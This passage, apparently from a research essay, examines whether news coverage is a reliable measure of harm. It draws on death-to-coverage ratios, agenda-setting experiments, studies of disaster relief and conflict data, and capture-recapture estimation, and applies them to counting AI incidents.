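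The published search for heart disease also contains a misprint, "hease heart". If the search ran in that form, it missed articles that repeat "heart disease" without another listed term such as "heart attack" or "cardiac". Even if the error had halved the count, the corrected ratio would be about 0.2, meaning heart disease would still have only a fifth of the coverage proportional to its share of deaths.

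Results can vary more than that across methods and periods. *Perceptions of control over different causes of death* reports that cancer got 13–14% of coverage in an earlier analysis published by Our World in Data. In the 2025 study, it got about 4%. This threefold difference makes the exact ratio for cancer unreliable, but the finding that cancer gets too little coverage for its share of deaths still holds. The difference is also small compared with the 450-fold gap between homicide and heart disease.

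### Very small denominators

The ratio for terrorism is much less stable than the ratio for homicide. According to *Charting deaths reality vs reported*, the earlier analysis began in 2018 as a data science project by students at the University of California, San Diego, who wanted to replicate Combs and Slovic. They compared American deaths with coverage in the New York Times and the Guardian. Owen (2019), writing for Nieman Lab, reports that they found homicide overrepresented by a factor of about 31 and terrorism by a factor of 3,900. In the later study, the factors were 43 for homicide and 18,240 for terrorism.

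This could have happened even if newsrooms changed little. Public Health Post's *Death Watch* notes that the earlier figures average coverage from 1999 to 2016. If the death figures cover the same years, they include the attacks of September 11, 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people. Spread over 18 years, they alone add about 165 deaths a year, ten times the total for 2023. If terrorism had killed 165 Americans in 2023 and the New York Times had printed the same articles, the ratio would have been about 1,800. In a year with no terrorism deaths, the ratio would be undefined.

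The numerator and denominator also cover different places. Acisu counted articles about terrorism in foreign conflicts, while the 16 deaths all occurred in the United States. Articles about the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023 could easily match a search for "terrorist" and "hostage", but the denominator excludes the people killed there. Acisu also repeated the analysis with worldwide deaths from 2021. Homicide and terrorism still received far more coverage than their share of deaths, and malaria and tuberculosis received almost none.

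Terrorism remains heavily over-covered under much less favourable assumptions. If the death count were 165 and only a tenth of the articles were about attacks in the United States, its ratio would still be about 180. But little can be learned about the press from the difference between 3,900 and 18,240. Media Cloud, the platform that supplied the article counts, confuses the two figures in its summary *Does the News Reflect What we die from?* (2025), which gives the later study's result for terrorism as "nearly 4,000 times".

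AI harms that have killed few people would have the same problem. If a new kind of accident kills one person this year and three the next, its ratio of coverage to deaths can fall by two-thirds while its share of coverage stays the same.

### Deaths as a measure of harm

Counting years of life lost instead of deaths gives more weight to the death of a 20-year-old than to that of a 90-year-old. Suppose that a murder victim loses 45 years on average and a person who dies of heart disease loses 10. The 450-fold gap in coverage per death then becomes a 100-fold gap per year of life lost. Homicide still gets far more coverage, but a good part of the original gap came from the choice of unit.

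The disability-adjusted life year counts time spent in poor health as well as time lost to early death. Using it could show a larger mismatch with press coverage. Bomlitz and Brezis expect that counting illness would make smoking and inactivity outweigh SARS and anthrax by even more, because smoking and inactivity cause years of heart disease, lung disease and diabetes.

A government setting priorities also needs to know how many deaths it could prevent. A common but untreatable disease may deserve research money but little spending on public warnings. However, the press can also neglect preventable deaths. Tobacco deaths are avoidable, yet tobacco got the least coverage of the ten causes in one of the databases that Pilar and colleagues used.

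Coverage that prevents deaths can make a hazard look more over-covered. Ritchie, whom Owen quotes, points out that information about cancer may send people to a doctor, and that information about suicide may lead someone to seek help. If articles about a hazard save lives, they raise its share of coverage and lower its share of deaths.

Past deaths are an especially poor guide to hazards that could suddenly grow. SARS killed almost nobody in the United States in 2003, so its coverage was far out of proportion to the deaths it caused there. Another coronavirus killed more than a million Americans from 2020. Nobody could have predicted that toll from the 2003 coverage, but an outbreak of an unfamiliar virus had signal value as a warning of possible future harm, which a comparison with one year's deaths leaves out.

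The death studies show that coverage has been out of proportion to deaths for decades, often by a very large factor. They don't show whether editors are wrong to cover deaths this way. Our World in Data does not want newspapers to match the death statistics and admits that its own publications don't match them either. The disproportion leads to an error when someone uses the number of articles to estimate the number of deaths.

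Researchers also cannot apply a ratio of 43 or 18,240 to AI. American death statistics have no category for AI, so a suicide encouraged by a chatbot is recorded only as a suicide. Most AI harms are not deaths. The death studies give good reason to suspect that the press over-covers sudden AI harms and under-covers slow ones, but measuring the size of this bias would require a count of AI harms from a source other than the news.

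## Experiments on what drives coverage and what coverage changes

Comparing coverage with death statistics shows how far the two differ, but not what makes coverage rise and fall or whether coverage changes anyone's priorities. To study those questions, researchers need cases where coverage of a hazard changes while the hazard stays the same. Some have used natural experiments, in which an unrelated event pushes a story off the news. Others have edited news programmes themselves or arranged for outlets to publish on randomly chosen dates.

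### Disasters during the Olympics

In May 1999, a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people. On the same day, a student shot and wounded six classmates at a school near Atlanta. The American television networks covered the shooting but not the storm, and the storm's victims received no US government relief. A storm of similar size had struck India about a year earlier, when there was less other news. The networks covered it, and two days later the American ambassador declared it a disaster, which entitled its victims to US government relief.

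Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, examined 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002 to find out whether television coverage leads the US government to send relief. Disasters in the news were 29 percentage points more likely to receive relief than others, but deadly disasters attract both coverage and aid. Adjusting for the numbers of people killed and affected cut the difference to between 13 and 16 points. Some of the remaining difference may reflect unrecorded suffering.

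They therefore looked for something that reduces coverage of a disaster without reducing the need for help. The Olympic Games qualify because the networks broadcast an average of 3.6 stories a day about them and an evening bulletin has a fixed length. A second measure, news pressure, is the time bulletins spend on their first three stories, averaged over the 40 days after a disaster. On the day in 1995 when a jury acquitted O.J. Simpson, those stories took sixteen and a half minutes, the most that year. Neither measure was significantly related to the number of people a disaster killed or affected.

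A disaster during the Olympics was about 5 percentage points less likely to appear in the news and 6 points less likely to receive relief. These are large drops, since the networks covered only about 10% of all disasters and about 20% received relief. A disaster during the Games needed three times as many deaths to have the same chance of relief as one at another time. A disaster in the busiest period for news needed six times as many deaths as one in the quietest.

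When the first three stories took 2.4 minutes longer, the chance of coverage fell by 4 percentage points and the chance of relief fell by 3. If busy news reduces relief only by displacing stories about disasters, about three-quarters of the disasters that lost coverage lost relief as a result. In an estimate that uses both measures and adjusts for severity, coverage raises the chance of relief by 68 points. The standard error is 25 points, so the true effect could be as low as about 20.

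The estimate applies only to borderline disasters, which the networks cover on a quiet day and drop on a busy one. The 2004 Indian Ocean earthquake was certain to receive relief, and many small disasters had no chance of it. Across all disasters, Eisensee and Strömberg think coverage raises the chance of relief by no more than about 16 percentage points on average.

The main objection is that a big event, such as a political crisis, might distract ambassadors as well as newsrooms, so relief could fall even if television had no influence. But when Eisensee and Strömberg left out the four Summer Games that had caused political disputes, the Olympics reduced relief by as much as before. When they left out the third of disasters with the most competing news each year, the estimated effect of coverage barely changed, though it became much less precise. It is hard to see why an ambassador would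 declare more disasters when there was little other news, unless coverage mattered.

An AI failure in the same week as an election or a terrorist attack would presumably also be less likely to make the news, and so less likely to enter a database built from news. Timing matters for a single incident, but its effects should roughly even out over many. Eisensee and Strömberg also found very strong lasting preferences for some types of hazard over others, which do not even out.

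### Deaths needed for equal coverage

The table gives the share of each type of disaster that the networks covered. It also gives the number of deaths each type needed, for every death in a volcanic disaster, to have the same chance of coverage. These ratios compare disasters that affect the same number of people in the same country at the same time.

| Type of disaster | Share covered | Deaths needed per volcano death |
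|---|---|---|
| Volcano | 30% | 1 |
| Earthquake | 33% | 2 |
| Storm | 14% | 280 |
| Flood | 9% | 674 |
| Epidemic | 2% | 1,696 |
| Drought | 4% | 2,395 |
| Food shortage | 3% | 38,920 |

The largest ratios extrapolate far beyond the data. The average volcanic disaster in the data killed 853 people, and a food shortage would have to kill 33 million to be as likely to make the news, but the deadliest disaster in the data killed 1.3 million. The ratio is so high because coverage rises slowly with deaths. A food shortage is 64 percentage points less likely to make the news than an eruption that kills as many people, and each tenfold increase in deaths adds only about 14 points, so it takes between four and five such increases to make up the difference. The data include only 38 food shortages, and changing their estimated coverage by one standard error (10 points) would change the ratio about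 fivefold.

The ranking of disaster types is more reliable than the ratios. The networks covered a third of earthquakes and 3% of food shortages, although the average food shortage killed nearly three times as many people. Natsios, who ran the US aid agency, explained that wars and famines offer fewer spectacular events to report, which fits the theories of news values. A disaster in Africa needed 45 times as many deaths as a similar one in Europe to have the same chance of coverage.

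Coverage also depended much more on deaths than on other harm. When the number of people injured, homeless or otherwise in need rose tenfold, the chance of relief rose by about 10 percentage points, but the chance of coverage rose by only about 3. Most AI harms kill nobody, so press salience may be an even worse guide to them than it is to disasters.

The same preferences appear in more recent coverage from many countries. Fetzer and Garg (2025) studied 135 million articles published since 2016 by 466 news sources in 123 countries. Foreign coverage of disasters favoured earthquakes, accidents and wildfires over floods, droughts and extreme temperatures, and was also strongly related to the number of deaths. As with the hazard events in the previous section, coverage can help to rank disasters of one type by severity but can mislead anyone comparing different types.

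### Coverage of long-running problems

When a problem lasts for years, researchers can check whether coverage rises and falls with it. In *The Issues of the Sixties* (1973), Funkhouser compared American coverage of the decade's main issues with public opinion and with the realities behind those issues. Coverage of the Vietnam War, campus unrest and urban riots peaked a year or two before the events did, so dating them by the number of articles would place them too early. In a companion paper, *Trends in Media Coverage of the Issues of the ′60s*, Funkhouser (1973) concluded that prominent issues "did not necessarily deserve the attention at the times they received it".

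Soroka (2012), in *The Gatekeeping Function*, used unemployment as a test case because it has an official monthly figure, whereas issues such as campus unrest have no obvious unit to measure. Soroka compared how often economic changes of each size and direction occur with how often they appear in the news. If unemployment rose in half of all months and fell in the other half, but three-quarters of the stories were about rises, a rise would be three times as likely as a fall to get through the newsroom's filter, which Soroka calls the gatekeeping function. Economic news became more frequent and more negative when the economy worsened, but hardly changed when it improved.

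A later study of three major American newspapers found no significant bias towards bad economic news, as Langton (2023) reports in *No negativity bias in economic news coverage, Federal Reserve research finds*. The researchers concluded that earlier studies had mistaken an asymmetry in the economy for a bias among editors. If unemployment jumps in a recession and then falls slowly for years, a newspaper that reports changes in proportion to their size will still print more dramatic stories about the rises.

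A blog post from Norges Bank, Norway's central bank, reports that negative coverage tends to increase months before unemployment does. Journalists talk to businesses and workers, so they can pick up changes that have not yet reached the official figures. This is good evidence that coverage can give early warning, which is most valuable where official figures are poor, as they are for AI harm. But Norges Bank could confirm the warnings only because unemployment figures eventually came out, and most AI harms will have no such figures.

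Even coverage that closely follows an official indicator can miss most of the people affected. In *Whose News*, Jacobs, Matthews and colleagues (2020) found that the tone of American economic news strongly tracked the fortunes of the richest households and responded little to changes in other people's incomes. They found no sign that journalists favour the rich. Reporters concentrate on totals such as economic growth, and in recent decades growth has gone disproportionately to the top. Similarly, reporters could accurately describe an AI system's average performance but overlook a group for whom it works badly.

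### The match between coverage and opinion

Even if coverage is a poor record of harm, it could still matter by changing people's priorities. McCombs and Shaw (1972) began the modern study of this effect with *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*. During the 1968 presidential campaign, they asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most. They also measured how much coverage the same issues received in the newspapers, magazines and television news available in the town. The voters' ranking of five main issues was almost identical to the ranking by coverage, with a correlation of about 0.97.

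More than 300 studies followed. McCombs reports in *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media* that most comparisons between coverage and public priorities produce correlations of at least 0.5. Chance cannot explain hundreds of mostly positive results, but any one of them is unreliable because people can usually name only a handful of issues, which leaves few to compare. With seven issues, a rank correlation must reach about 0.71 to be statistically significant. McCombs counts a correlation of 0.39 across seven issues, from a 1986 mayoral election in Machida, Japan, as a modest positive result, but chance alone would produce a match at least that close about one time in five.

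The correlation also describes voters as a group. If 60 voters care only about crime and 40 only about the war, their combined ranking could match the newspapers' ranking even though no voter has the same priorities as the press. A single survey also cannot show what caused the match. Voters may have learned their priorities from the news, editors may have printed what voters already cared about, or both may have responded to the same events.

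McCombs reports that in Funkhouser's data, news magazines' coverage of issues in the 1960s had a correlation of 0.78 with answers to Gallup's question about the country's most important problem. If coverage and public opinion had both simply reflected events, coverage should also have followed events closely, but on several major issues it did not.

### Altered newscasts and randomised articles

In *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs* (1982), Iyengar, Peters and Kinder directly tested whether news changes people's priorities by altering the news they watched. They paid residents of New Haven, Connecticut, $20 each to watch the evening news at Yale for four days. The participants believed they were seeing the previous night's broadcast, but the researchers had replaced some stories with older ones that a network had actually aired.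 In the first experiment, 13 people saw four stories about weaknesses in American defence and 15 people saw none.

Before the broadcasts, the first group ranked defence sixth out of eight national problems. A day after the last broadcast, it ranked defence second, while the other group's ranking stayed about the same. The strength of America's armed forces was the same for both groups, so the extra coverage must have caused the difference. In the second experiment, pollution rose from fifth to second after five stories about it, and defence rose from sixth to fourth after five stories.

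Eight stories about inflation had no effect. Iyengar and colleagues point out that participants had already rated its importance at 18.5 out of 20, which left little room for an increase. People also notice rising prices whenever they shop, so they may have relied less on television to judge inflation's importance. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

Remembering more of the stories did not make people more likely to change their priorities. Those who mentally argued with the stories changed their priorities less, and they tended to know more about politics. Coverage also altered how participants judged the former president, Jimmy Carter. After the defence stories in the second experiment, people's ratings of Carter's record on defence correlated at 0.88 with their ratings of his overall performance, compared with 0.53 among those who had not seen the stories. Coverage can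 therefore affect both which problems people think are serious and which failures they hold a leader responsible for.

The two experiments had only 72 participants in total. Viewing sessions, not individuals, were assigned at random, so a talkative person in one session could have influenced several results. The second questionnaire came one day after the final broadcast, so the experiments don't show how long the effect lasts.

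King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*, tested a similar effect outside the laboratory. They recruited 48 mostly small American news outlets, which agreed to write about subjects the researchers had approved and to publish on randomly chosen dates. The random dates matter because outlets normally write about a subject when something has happened, and people would discuss that event anyway. According to the Harvard Gazette, three outlets writing about the same national policy were enough to have an effect.

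Over the following week, people wrote 13,166 more posts on Twitter about the policy area than they otherwise would have. King and colleagues describe this as an increase of about 62.7% relative to one day's volume, which implies about 21,000 posts on a normal day. The extra posts therefore amount to roughly 9% of a normal week's total. That is still a lot for a few small outlets, and the effect was similar across different groups of people. But people can post about a subject without thinking it deserves more money or regulation, and critics of a policy post about it too.

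### Misjudged deaths and AI headlines

People's errors in judging the size of hazards also resemble the imbalances in the news. Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, asked people to estimate how many Americans died each year from 41 causes. The estimates rose with the true figures but much too slowly, so people overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. They thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, when in fact disease killed about 16 times as many. They also thought homicide was about as common as fatal strokes, which were about 11 times as common.

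The newspapers that Combs and Slovic studied also gave accidents and homicide far more space than their share of deaths warranted. This fits the idea that people judge frequency by how easily they can recall examples, and that many of those examples come from newspapers. It does not prove that newspapers caused the errors, because people also hear a lot about murder from films and conversations, and editors may print stories about murder because readers already find it frightening.

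*Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested some critics' claim that warnings about AI destroying humanity distract people from harms that are already happening, such as discrimination and misinformation. Its three survey experiments randomly assigned 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain to read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks, but no less concerned about immediate harms. Overall, participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophic risks.

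The result is strong evidence against a simple trade-off in people's minds, at least after brief exposure. People can rate two risks higher without rating any other lower, because the ratings do not have to add up to a fixed total. But a half-hour bulletin has a fixed length, which is why the Olympics displaced news of disasters, and budgets and parliamentary time are also limited. Stories about extinction could therefore take space or money from immediate harms even if readers remain just as worried about those harms, and a survey of readers cannot test that.

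### When the press follows

Influence can also run from officials and the public to the press. Mermin, whom Eisensee and Strömberg quote, found that influential politicians had spoken about the crisis in Somalia before television decided to cover it, which showed journalists that it was important enough to deserve airtime. The American intervention there in 1992 is nevertheless a common example of television driving foreign policy. Eisensee and Strömberg used the Olympics partly because officials who plan to send relief may alert the press themselves, which would make coverage appear to cause a decision that came before it.

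Timing alone often can't show whether coverage shapes public concern or follows it. Before the 1997 elections in Buenos Aires, the correlation between the ranking of issues in five newspapers and the ranking of issues residents named rose from 0.43 in September to 0.80 in October. McCombs takes this as a sign that voters learned from the news as the election approached. But the correlation could also have risen because newspapers paid more attention to what voters were asking about.

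The public does not always adopt the press's priorities. In McCombs's view, Americans largely rejected the Clinton–Lewinsky scandal as a basis for judging the president's record, despite months of intense coverage. McCombs argues that coverage sets priorities only when people find the subject relevant, and that its influence is strongest when they are also uncertain about it.

Randomised experiments have repeatedly shown that news coverage can change what people discuss and consider important. The evidence that the public influences coverage is weaker and rests more on histories such as Somalia's. That influence may still be strong in everyday life, but the experiments cannot measure how much editors normally respond to readers or politicians, because the researchers decide what the news will be.

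### Why opinion polls cannot validate coverage

Coverage can change what people worry about, so a poll that matches coverage is not independent evidence of harm. The same problem arises if editors choose stories to match readers' worries.

In a hypothetical case, four AI harms injure 1,000, 500, 100 and 10 people a year, and newspapers, which prefer rarer and stranger cases, cover them in the opposite order. Readers have no other information, so they rank the harms by how much coverage each gets. A poll of those readers then agrees perfectly with the coverage, although both reverse the true order. Polling more people would make the result more precise but no more accurate.

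Real polls are more informative than this because people also learn from their own lives, but how much a poll adds depends on the hazard. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) reviewed the research and found the best support for agenda-setting on issues that do not directly touch most people's lives, such as foreign policy and government scandals. Many AI harms are similar. A job applicant rarely knows whether software rejected the application, and nobody can tell from experience how likely an AI-assisted biological attack is. Polls about such harms are the least independent of the news. Asking people whether they have lost money to a caller with a cloned voice gives better evidence than asking how worrying such calls are, although news stories may still affect the answers by helping victims recognise what happened.

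Checking coverage against government decisions can be similarly circular. Eisensee and Strömberg found that television coverage of foreign disasters brought about some of the US relief, so the agreement between coverage and relief does not by itself show that the networks had identified the greatest need.

Even official records of harm may not be fully independent of press coverage. Relief workers often collect casualty figures, and the US aid agency was one of the main suppliers of such data. Eisensee and Strömberg lacked complete figures for 44% of the disasters they studied, and they warn that whether figures exist may depend on whether relief arrived. A disaster that television ignored could therefore be missing from the records that would show it deserved attention. Similarly, if a regulator investigates mainly the AI failures that make headlines, its case files will match press coverage.

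## News-based counts checked against independent records

Official records can miss more than the news does. In 2015 the Guardian, a British newspaper, started a database called The Counted to list everyone police killed in the United States. *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics* (Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues, 2017) compared that year's list with the official death statistics and estimated that the newspaper had found 93.1% of the deaths, while the official statistics had identified 44.9%.

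This is the strongest evidence for news-based counts. Similar comparisons for wars and disease outbreaks have been less favourable, and the reasons help show which AI harms a news-based count could measure.

### Deaths caused by American police

Guardian staff searched the web for news reports, and readers could send in cases. Local news coverage confirmed all the deaths in the database except five, which the paper's own reporters uncovered. The official figures come from death certificates. Software or trained staff assign each death one or more cause codes, and the "legal intervention" codes cover injuries that police inflict in the course of their duties.

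Feldman and colleagues removed 60 of the newspaper's 1,146 deaths because they did not fit the official definition. Some were pedestrians whom police cars had hit by accident. The researchers then searched the national death records for the remaining 1,086 people and found 991, of whom only 444 (45%) had a legal intervention code. Assuming the same rate for the 95 people they could not find, they calculated that 487 deaths were on both lists and 599 were only on the newspaper's. Another 36 were only in the official statistics.

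The official system had usually recorded the death but got the cause wrong, mainly because the coroner or medical examiner had not mentioned the police on the death certificate. The most common wrong code was assault, with 471 deaths. Errors were especially frequent when no gun was involved. Of 46 people who died after police used a Taser, only six had the right code, while others were coded as accidents, heart or lung disease, or mental disorders.

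Some of the errors may be deliberate. *Fatal police violence by race and state in the USA, 1980–2019*, a later study, points out a conflict of interest, since the state is responsible for both the violence and the reporting of it. Journalists have found cases where police agencies withheld documents from death investigators or pressed them not to call a death a homicide, though nobody knows how often this happens.

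A local reporter has no such reason to leave the police out, because their involvement makes the death newsworthy. Most of these deaths are also sudden and violent, with a known time and place and a victim the reporter can name. Editors prefer to cover such deaths, so the news is a good source for finding police killings, even though it is a poor way to compare homicide with heart disease.

The Guardian's success is little evidence about press salience, however, because its database gave each death one entry, however many articles covered it. The study therefore supports using news reports to find and count events of one kind, but not using the number of articles to decide how much those events matter. The Guardian also had staff who looked for cases. A database that relies on people to submit articles could miss many deaths that local papers had reported.

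### Estimating what both lists missed

To calculate that the newspaper had found 93.1% of the deaths, Feldman and colleagues needed to know how many deaths were on neither list. They estimated this number using capture-recapture, a method from ecology. A biologist catches some fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back, then makes a second catch. If 40% of the second catch is marked, the first catch probably contained about 40% of the fish in the lake.

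The same reasoning works for lists of events. Suppose that list A has 200 events, list B has 150, and 60 are on both. List A then contains 60 of list B's 150 events, or 40%. If it also contains 40% of all events, the total is 500:

**estimated total = events on list A × events on list B ÷ events on both = 200 × 150 ÷ 60 = 500**

Now suppose the people who compile the lists read the same newspapers. They will tend to find and miss the same events, so the lists might share 100 events instead of 60. The true total is 500 in both columns of this invented example.

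| | Independent lists | Lists drawn from the same newspapers |
|---|---|---|
| Events on list A | 200 | 200 |
| Events on list B | 150 | 150 |
| Events on both | 60 | 100 |
| Events on at least one list | 290 | 250 |
| Estimated total | 500 | 300 |
| Estimated number missed | 210 | 50 |
| True number missed | 210 | 250 |

The lists that draw on the same newspapers look 83% complete because they contain 250 of an estimated 300 events, but that is only half of the true total. Their close agreement should be a warning, even though it makes them look more reliable.

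The assumption that most often fails is independence, which requires that an event's presence on one list not make it more or less likely to be on the other. Shared sources can break this assumption. So can large differences in how conspicuous events are, because both lists will tend to contain the conspicuous ones even if their compilers have nothing in common. Events that neither compiler could ever find don't affect the estimate. If the example had another 500 events that left no public trace, the formula would still give 500, half of the new total.

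The lists must also cover the same kind of event in the same place and period, and researchers must recognise when two entries describe the same event. If they overlooked 20 of the 60 matches in the example, the estimate would rise from 500 to 750. Names and dates of death made matching fairly easy for police killings. Matching two vague reports of a chatbot giving dangerous advice to an unnamed user would be harder.

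For the police deaths, the formula gives 1,086 × 523 ÷ 487, or about 1,166, so about 44 deaths were missing from both lists. Independence is doubtful here too, because police departments supply information to both journalists and coroners. Feldman and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation, assuming the strongest dependence that earlier researchers had found between comparable lists, which were records of killings in Syria. The estimated total rose only to 1,233, and the share of deaths that the newspaper had recorded fell to 88%.

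A larger doubt comes from Lum and Ball, who estimated an average of 1,250 deaths a year from two police-based lists covering most of 2003 to 2011. (Feldman and colleagues first gave this figure as 1,500 and later corrected it.) Lum and Ball thought that allowing for police agencies that reported nothing would add another 30%, bringing the estimate to about 1,625 a year. If that many people died in 2015, the newspaper found about two-thirds of them. The gap might reflect a real change in the number of deaths, or errors in either estimate. Whatever the true total, the newspaper's list contained twice as many deaths as the official one.

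Applying the formula to the AIID and the OECD's AIM would probably give a total that is much too low, because both draw on the news.

### Attacks in Afghanistan

Reporters can reach an American street much more easily than a remote valley in a war. Researchers who built conflict databases from the news had little to check them against until WikiLeaks published military records from Afghanistan. American and allied forces had kept these records for their own use, so they had less reason to distort them.

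In *The higher the better?*, Weidmann (2013) compared these records with ACLED, a database of political violence that relies on media reports. For 2008 and 2009, ACLED listed 2,568 deadly clashes between insurgents and government or allied troops, and the military records listed 3,559. Weidmann also checked, for each province and month, whether each source listed at least one deadly clash. The sources agreed in 692 of 816 province-months, with a correlation of 0.68.

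Agreement was much weaker at a finer scale. The correlation was 0.29 for counts by district and week, and 0.15 for counts by three-day period in squares about 20 kilometres wide. News reports often place an attack in the nearest town, which can explain some of the mismatch in the square counts. Weidmann doubts that it explains the mismatch in the district counts, because reports usually name the right district.

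A later comparison, which Weidmann described for the political science site Good Authority, covered 1,077 clashes that appeared in both the military records and another news-based database. The two recorded locations were within 15 kilometres of each other in only about half of these cases. Casualty counts agreed in about half, and where they differed, the media did not systematically exaggerate. The details of reported events may therefore be fairly accurate even where many events go unreported.

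Weidmann also found that gaps in reporting could lead researchers to conclude wrongly that mobile phones increase insurgent violence, perhaps by helping insurgents to organise. Phones also help witnesses to contact journalists, which can make attacks more likely to be reported. Weidmann (2015), in *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data*, checked which attacks in the military records had reached the international news, and found that attacks in areas with phone coverage were more likely to do so. Phones appeared to increase violence in the news-based data but had no effect in the military data.

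The size of this problem probably varies. *Communication Technology and Reports on Political Violence*, a study of Africa from 2008 to 2010, found that access to communication technology improved reporting only very slightly. However, it measured the quality of reporting by how precisely the records dated each event, and this measure cannot detect events that nobody reported.

Weidmann proposes a check for researchers who have no military records. An attack that kills 20 people will make the news with or without phone coverage, so reporting bias should be weaker for severe events. If the apparent effect of phones shrinks as attacks become deadlier, reporting bias is the likely cause. The check showed this pattern when applied to an earlier study of phones and violence in Africa.

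A similar check could help with AI incidents. If minor incidents in a database triple while deaths stay level, the rise may come mostly from greater press interest. This pattern would not prove that, because a new product could increase minor harms without killing anyone, and there may be too few deaths to show a trend.

### Killings in Syria and Iraq

Price and Ball (2014), in *Big Data, Selection Bias, and the Statistical Patterns of Mortality in Conflict*, warn that a change in the probability that killings are reported can produce a false trend. If killings fell from 1,000 in March to 800 in April while the share that a list recorded rose from 30% to 45%, the recorded count would rise from 300 to 360.

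In the Syrian governorate of Tartus, four groups kept lists of people killed in the civil war. All four lists show a peak in May 2013, when a massacre reportedly took place in the town of Banias. Three of them show little violence before or after, so the massacre looks like an isolated event. The fourth shows that killings had risen steadily for a year. An aid agency with only those three lists might have concluded that Tartus was fairly safe until that month. Price and Ball warn that the fourth list may also be incomplete, because nobody knows how many killings all four groups missed.

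Records are much more likely to include large events than small ones. Price and Ball describe a study by Carpenter and colleagues that compared US military records of the war in Iraq with Iraq Body Count, which draws mainly on media reports. The study found likely matches between the two for 94.1% of events that killed at least 20 people, but for only 17.4% of killings with a single victim. If one side used car bombs and the other shot people one at a time, the records would exaggerate the share of deaths caused by the side using car bombs.

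Adding news sources does not necessarily make a count more complete. Price and Ball counted how many of Iraq Body Count's hundred main sources had reported each event. Nearly a third of the single-victim killings had only one source, and almost none had three or more. Relatively few of the largest events had only one. Another outlet that favoured the same kinds of events would mostly add reports of the large ones.

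This is a particular problem for AI systems that harm people one at a time. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to a thousand people in private, each case is a small event that is easy to miss. A single software failure that injured a thousand hospital patients in one day would be much harder to overlook.

### Disease outbreaks

Health agencies use news reports to detect epidemics early. HealthMap, one of the best-known systems, automatically collects reports from news sites, expert discussions and official bodies, and sorts them by disease and place. Evaluations of such systems measure how early they detect outbreaks, what share they detect (their sensitivity) and how many of their alarms are false.

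News reports of outbreaks appear slightly earlier than official ones, but the gap has shrunk. *Comparing timeliness, content, and disease severity* (Bahk, Scales and colleagues, 2015) compared the first official and unofficial reports of 111 outbreaks in 2012 and found that the official report came a median of 1.26 days later. An earlier study of outbreaks between 1996 and 2006 had found a delay of 16 days. The two reports contained the same information in 61% of cases, so the faster report was usually no less accurate.

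The 111 outbreaks were among 170 that official sources had reported. The other 59, or 35%, had no unofficial report in HealthMap. Bahk and colleagues started from official reports, so their study cannot show how often unofficial reports were false.

Ganser, Thiébaut and Buckeridge (2022), in *Global Variations in Event-Based Surveillance for Disease Outbreak Detection*, tested a measure much closer to press salience. They compared sudden rises in weekly influenza reports in 24 countries with laboratory-confirmed cases. The reports came from HealthMap and EIOS, a World Health Organization system that combines several feeds. The rises coincided with 175 of 238 outbreaks (73.5%), but came within two weeks of the start of only 22 (9.2%). The share of rises in HealthMap reports that matched an outbreak ranged from 9% to 100% across countries.

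The number of news reports was a poor guide even to when an influenza outbreak had begun. Ganser and colleagues acknowledge that influenza is a hard test, because it returns every year and editors may not find it newsworthy. News monitoring has detected Ebola before official bodies did. The laboratory counts are also imperfect, since they include only people who sought medical care. Influenza is still a relevant case for anyone who wants to rank familiar hazards by coverage.

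Searching more sources catches more outbreaks but produces more false alarms. Ganser and colleagues describe an earlier evaluation in which HealthMap detected 43% of bird flu outbreaks, and 12% of its alarms were correct. Combining six systems raised detection to 93% but lowered the share of correct alarms to 7%.

People can remove false alarms by reading the articles, but that takes time. At the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, officers check EIOS every working day. In *Design and implementation of an evaluation framework*, Martín-Sánchez, Esquevin and colleagues (2026) found that the officers reported 20 relevant health threats during two weeks in July 2023, 16 of which they had found through EIOS. The officers' 56 chosen sources produced 1,138 articles. A wider search of more than 1,000 sources produced 35,546 articles but improved detection only slightly, and the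 number of relevant threats per 1,000 articles fell from 13.2 to 0.5.

*Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that South Korea's disease control agency found 425 events in 99,945 articles over about five months. The agency detected eight of these events an average of 20 days before the World Health Organization listed them. More than 99% of the articles did not lead to a separate event, but for those eight, a few articles that someone read and checked were very useful.

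Language also affects which outbreaks make the news. Rodde, Hammami and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling the drivers of outbreak communication in online media news*, studied 199 bird flu outbreaks that appeared in both the news and official records. The odds that a given source reported an outbreak were 1.76 times as high in countries where English is an official language as in other countries. The study excluded outbreaks that no news source had mentioned, so the true imbalance could be larger.

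### Which AI harms a news count could measure

News-based counts have worked best for deaths that happen at a known time and place, where the cause is obvious to people at the scene and local journalists can get there. Someone also has to search the news systematically, using a fixed definition of what to count. Counts have worked less well for small events, remote places and conditions too common to be news. Even a good count supports broad comparisons better than fine ones, as the Afghan records show.

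The table applies these conditions to five AI harms. The entries are judgements based on how similar each harm is to cases researchers have checked.

| Harm | Distinct and severe event? | Could a reporter see AI's role? | Likely use of a news count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A driverless car kills a pedestrian | Yes | Usually | A fairly complete total where local news is strong |
| A person dies by suicide after a chatbot encouraged it | Yes | Only if someone finds and shares the conversation | A minimum |
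| Police arrest the wrong person after a facial recognition match | Distinct, but rarely deadly | Only if police disclose the match | A minimum |
| A criminal uses a cloned voice to steal money | Distinct, but often small | The victim may suspect it but be unable to prove it | Discovering new methods of fraud |
| Hiring software unfairly rejects applicants | No | Rarely | Showing that the problem exists |

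Deaths from driverless cars are the closest comparison to police killings. A crash leaves a damaged vehicle, witnesses and a victim, and the absence of a driver is itself newsworthy. Police and safety regulators may also keep records of crashes, which would give researchers a second list. Researchers would need to check how regulators learn about crashes, because the lists are not independent if regulators open files after reading the news.

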